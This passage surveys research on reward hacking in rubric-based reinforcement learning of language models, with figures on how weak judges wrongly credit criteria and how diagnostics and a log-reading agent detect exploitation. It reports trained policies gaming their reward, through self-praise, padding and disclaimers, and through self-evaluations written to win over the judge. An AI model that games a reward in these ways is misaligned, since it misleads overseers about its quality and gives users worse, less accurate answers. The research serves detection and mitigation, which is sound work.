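Online training also depends more on the quality of the judge. When Li and colleagues repeated their medical training with four judges, HealthBench scores were 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and about 66 with two larger ones. Yet the judges' agreement with people on 940 criteria barely improved beyond 30 billion parameters. A check on a fixed set of answers can miss weaknesses that matter once a policy trains against the judge. Including penalties lowered the HealthBench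 score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria.

This is harder to fix online because judging takes time and compute. Viswanathan and colleagues could score every criterion 25 times with a 72-billion-parameter judge because they needed to grade each answer only once. The scoring took about four days on eight high-end processors. Li and colleagues decided against using their largest judge for online training because it was several times slower than the others. A developer who trains online will often have to use a smaller judge, and so has more reason to write the answer into the criterion instead of relying on the judge to know it.

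## How trained models exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This doesn't require intent, because GRPO reinforces any behavior that scores well, even when the high score is a mistake.

A model can exploit a rubric through a judge error or a rubric gap. In a judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't satisfy. Suppose an answer to the carbon dioxide question recommends bubbling the gas through limewater but doesn't mention what to look for. If the judge passes it on "The answer says that the limewater turns milky," its score rises from 5/12 to 10/12. In a rubric gap, every verdict is correct, but the rubric has no criterion for something that makes the answer bad. An answer could satisfy all three positive criteria, avoid the splint error and score a perfect 1 while also claiming that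 carbon dioxide is flammable and putting two pages about the carbon cycle before the test. A more accurate judge would avoid the first error but still give the second answer full marks.

Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) measures both problems. Five of its six authors had helped develop the method in the company's earlier rubric papers.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

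The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 scientific ones, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then used the same rubrics to grade answers from each stage of training. The panel had no influence on training, so if scores rise with the training judge but not with the panel, the likely cause is error by the training judge.

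Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers. All figures are percentages:

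| Subject and training judge | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's high starting rates partly reflect how few criteria the untrained model met. Wrong passes made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts before training, but the model met only about a quarter of the criteria, so wrong passes were already a large part of the credit the model received.

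The exploitation rate can rise simply because real learning has slowed, even if the policy is no better at fooling the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a different random 10% of 1,000 unmet criteria at each check. Of these 100 false passes, 90 are new each time. If the policy also learns to meet 140 more criteria between two checks, 39% of the new credits are false. If it later learns to meet only 48 more, the figure is 65%, although the judge is as accurate as before.

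The scores are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then falling to 0.277. The drop is about a fifth of the gain, although the paper gives 25%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. So training with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, improved the model, but the later steps undid some of the improvement.

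Using larger models didn't solve the problem. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, gave about one-seventh as many mistaken credits as GPT-4o-mini. Some of those may be the panel's mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B matched experts about as well as the panel members did on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. In medicine, its macro-F1, an average of accuracy on passes and failures, was 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. A gap of about four points between the two judges on a fixed set of answers therefore accompanied a very large difference in mistaken credits once a policy had trained against them.

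### What kinds of mistakes judges make

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 mistaken credits and a smaller model sort the explanations. The examples below, for the carbon dioxide question, are invented. The paper doesn't link the mistakes to the five principles, so the last column is an interpretation:

| Mistake | Share | Example | Principle breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires the milkiness and its cause, and the answer gives only the milkiness. | Atomic |
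| Accepting a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of why limewater works, and the answer only recommends it. | Usually atomic |
| Inferring a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | The answer calls limewater a reliable test, and the judge assumes that it describes the result. | None |
| Checking only the general topic | 21.1% | The answer discusses limewater but gives the wrong result. | None |
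| Accepting a related but different concept | 8.3% | The answer names calcium chloride instead of calcium carbonate. | None |

By this count, about half of the mistakes involve criteria that a writer could have split. The judge's instructions already said to fail an answer that misses any part of a criterion, so repeating that rule is unlikely to help much. Splitting the criterion gives the judge a separate question about each part, but a lenient judge could still infer the missing part. The paper also doesn't report how many of the criteria had several parts.

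For the other half, the criterion may be well written, but a calibration loop like the one Mehta and colleagues use can still expose the judge's mistake before training. When a criterion has an exact answer, a program can make the comparison, as in *Robust Rubric Rewards*.

The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Using a better judge therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but the same kinds will probably remain.

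### A warning sign from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. The policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers do this for 300 prompts.
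2. A program computes the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view.
3. It computes the same quantity for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the second figure minus the first, averaged over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\bigl[\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\bigr]$$

If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. Removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less likely on average, because $e^{-0.3}$ is about 0.74. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write as if it had been given the rubric.

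The answers written with the rubric in view are a demanding target. The untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the criteria, while the panel's score for ordinary answers never passed 0.38 in the GPT-4o-mini run. So the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria, and mainly had to learn which criteria a rubric would contain.

Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward showed no sign of this. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100 across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward. The diagnostic works, but it saved only a small amount.

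The diagnostic also can't detect a rubric gap. Its target consists of answers that follow the rubric, so if the rubric rewards the wrong things, the diagnostic improves as the policy moves toward the wrong answers. In both runs with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving until the end, while other judges rated the answers as getting worse overall.

### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, get around this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scores the answer on the rubric. Another gives a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature that has nothing to do with quality:

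$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately. They tried four features: particular words, a particular format, a tone that favors blessings, and self-praise, in which the answer praises its own quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench.

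The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers are rare on those tasks and the policy seldom tried them. The researchers date the onset of exploitation to the step when the bonus noticeably inflates the reward and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, chose the most frequent result, and report the earliest and latest as a range:

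| Feature rewarded | Task | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well than in poor ones. Exploitation tended to begin later where the ratio was lower. A plausible reason is that when a feature mostly appears in bad answers, their low rubric scores discourage it despite the bonus. Six runs can't establish this firmly, but a developer who sees no self-praise after 400 steps can't assume it will never appear.

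Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The format bias was the exception, probably because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the other three at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time.

Self-praise appeared last and did the most harm. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7, compared with 33.3 after ordinary rubric training and 23.7 after training with the bonus. But the VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores for some of the same features. If so, a good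 result from another model judge doesn't rule out exploitation.

The planted biases are also very strong. The researchers count a rubric score above 0.5 as completing the task, so the bonus can double the reward of an answer that barely passes. Models might take longer to learn to exploit smaller natural biases, or might never learn to.

These failures don't violate any of the five principles. The bonus is separate from the rubric, so changing the criteria couldn't remove it, and the experiment can't show whether better criteria would make a judge less biased. In practice, self-praise can probably sway the verdict more easily on a vague criterion such as "The answer is helpful" than on a specific one such as "The answer says that the limewater turns milky."

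Self-praise also appears when researchers don't plant it. Wang and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) among earlier reports of self-praise, flattery and excessive length in rubric training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions another team whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to win over the judge. That team proposed criteria against such tricks. A judge can easily check whether an answer contains comments on its own quality, but such criteria only cover tricks that someone has already noticed.

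### Finding exploitation in the training logs

Wang and colleagues built a detection agent to find new exploits. The agent is a language model that investigates the training logs with analysis tools. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the policy has learned to exploit, measures how often it appears, and narrows down the training step at which it became common.

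The agent found exploitation in all six runs. With its best underlying model, its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps, and most of the total error came from the format run, where exploitation began gradually. Four versions of a general coding agent also found exploitation in every run, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of sixteen evenly spaced steps, missed the exploitation in half of the runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help.

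Comparing answers over time is sensible, because a closing phrase that looks harmless in one answer becomes suspicious when it spreads to nearly all of them. But the comparison with the simple monitor is uneven, since the agent had no limit on how much of the logs it could read. All six runs also contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent also worked on complete logs, which included the late answers, whereas during live training it would have to recognize the pattern before it was obvious.

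### Full marks for a worse answer

The Scale AI researchers also tested for rubric gaps. They took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, where judge error was limited, and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the panel of three models graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the two methods disagreed on 312 of 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubrics and the untrained model without them.

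Without the rubrics, the panel rated five qualities and the answer overall, from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the test on HealthBench:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
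| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Here too, a stronger training judge reduced the fall in overall quality, by roughly half in medicine and by more in science. But the untrained model still won most comparisons judged without a rubric in all four runs.

The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they penalize almost exactly the ways the trained model's answers had changed. No people compared the answers, so the size of the preference for the untrained model depends partly on those instructions.

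### Why the rubrics rewarded longer answers

The researchers sorted the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which an answer satisfies by including something, held 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content, held 8.6%. This table shows how the share satisfied changed during training, in percent:

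| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| No false statements | Absence | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
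| Other things to avoid | Absence | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Specific statements, which require more knowledge, improved much less.

Presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the average score on a 100-point rubric scale, while the decline on absence criteria lowered it by less than 0.2. If the trained model had violated every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, leaving a net gain of 9 points. The penalty for saying something wrong was therefore too small to outweigh the reward for saying more.

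Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria satisfied (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The researchers don't claim that these correlations show presence criteria caused the decline.

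Each of these criteria could be atomic, objective and self-contained, and the rubric could be free of overlap. The rubric is collectively exhaustive in the narrow sense, because it covers the prompt's requests. It doesn't meet the broader definition, which requires covering everything that should affect the score, because faults such as padding and false claims mostly don't affect it. Adding one 1-point criterion against false claims to a 50-point list of things to include could technically satisfy even the broader definition, since none of the principles concerns the balance of weights.

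The imbalance was partly deliberate, because penalties had lowered the HealthBench score of RubricHub's own model. But presence criteria, which check whether an answer includes something, hold 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench. The benchmark therefore favors a model that includes more, which made it a poor test of whether penalties improve answers.

The paper suggests giving absence criteria more weight, adding penalties for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training, but it tests none of these. Adding weight to existing absence criteria is the easiest to try, but it also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on them. Updating the rubric can catch faults that emerge during training, but Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can drift from their original purpose when the rubric and the policy change together. Writing broader criteria recovered only part of the lost quality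 in the ProRubric experiments.

### When the rubric prefers the imitation

The medical judges noticed the padding once they put the rubric aside, but researchers at Meta found a case where doing so didn't help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote and judged. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's version to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard rubric that GPT-5.6 wrote for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

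Length can't explain much of this, because the researchers gave the writers the original section's length as a target. They blame the rubrics, which listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model could satisfy these rubrics by summarizing the whole paper in the introduction. The human author lost points for deliberately leaving most of that material for later.

A rubric writer who takes "collectively exhaustive" to mean that every fact needs a criterion will produce a rubric that lists facts to include but has no criterion for what to leave out. One such criterion would be "The introduction leaves the detailed numerical results to later sections." It is checkable and self-contained, but the writer has to know what a good introduction omits.

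The study assumes that the originals are better and doesn't test this with readers. *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some support from one person's judgment. Its author compared human text with a model's rewrites of it, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while a model judge preferred it in only 5%.

Meta's remedy is to learn the rubrics from expert writing:

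1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have a model write its own versions.
2. A language model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics, so that the resulting rubrics score the experts' passages higher than the model's.
3. The policy trains on rubrics written from these instructions.
4. The process repeats with the improved policy's writing in place of the old.

In a trial with thirteen papers, the experts went from trailing the model by an average of 4.2 points on held-out papers to leading it by 2.76. The learned rubrics rewarded restraint and a focus on the section's purpose. However, the method rewards any criterion that separates experts from the model, whether or not it concerns quality. The researchers told the reviser to ignore superficial signs of machine writing, but that instruction is only as reliable as any other in a prompt.

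Qwen3.5-27B was then trained over two rounds, and GPT-5.6 graded the results on three sets of learned rubrics, with scores scaled so that the human originals score 10. On the third set, which Qwen3.5-27B hadn't trained on, its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. On the second set, eight of the ten models outscored the human originals. Evidently, rubrics written to expose one model's weaknesses can again give model writing higher scores than human writing when the writer and the judge change.

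The evidence from human judges is limited. The researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 cases. With so few judgments, the true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 99%. In a similar test on stories, the trained model won 19 of 20. Neither test compared the trained model's writing with the human originals or with the output of a model trained on standard rubrics, so the tests show that training improved the writing but don't show that learning the rubrics from experts was the reason.

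Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that one of the researchers claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem" when Meta first announced the work in September. The full report is more cautious because the trained model's score on Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. The model had to write each section from just a title and a heading, and a rubric that rewards restraint can't supply facts the model doesn't know.
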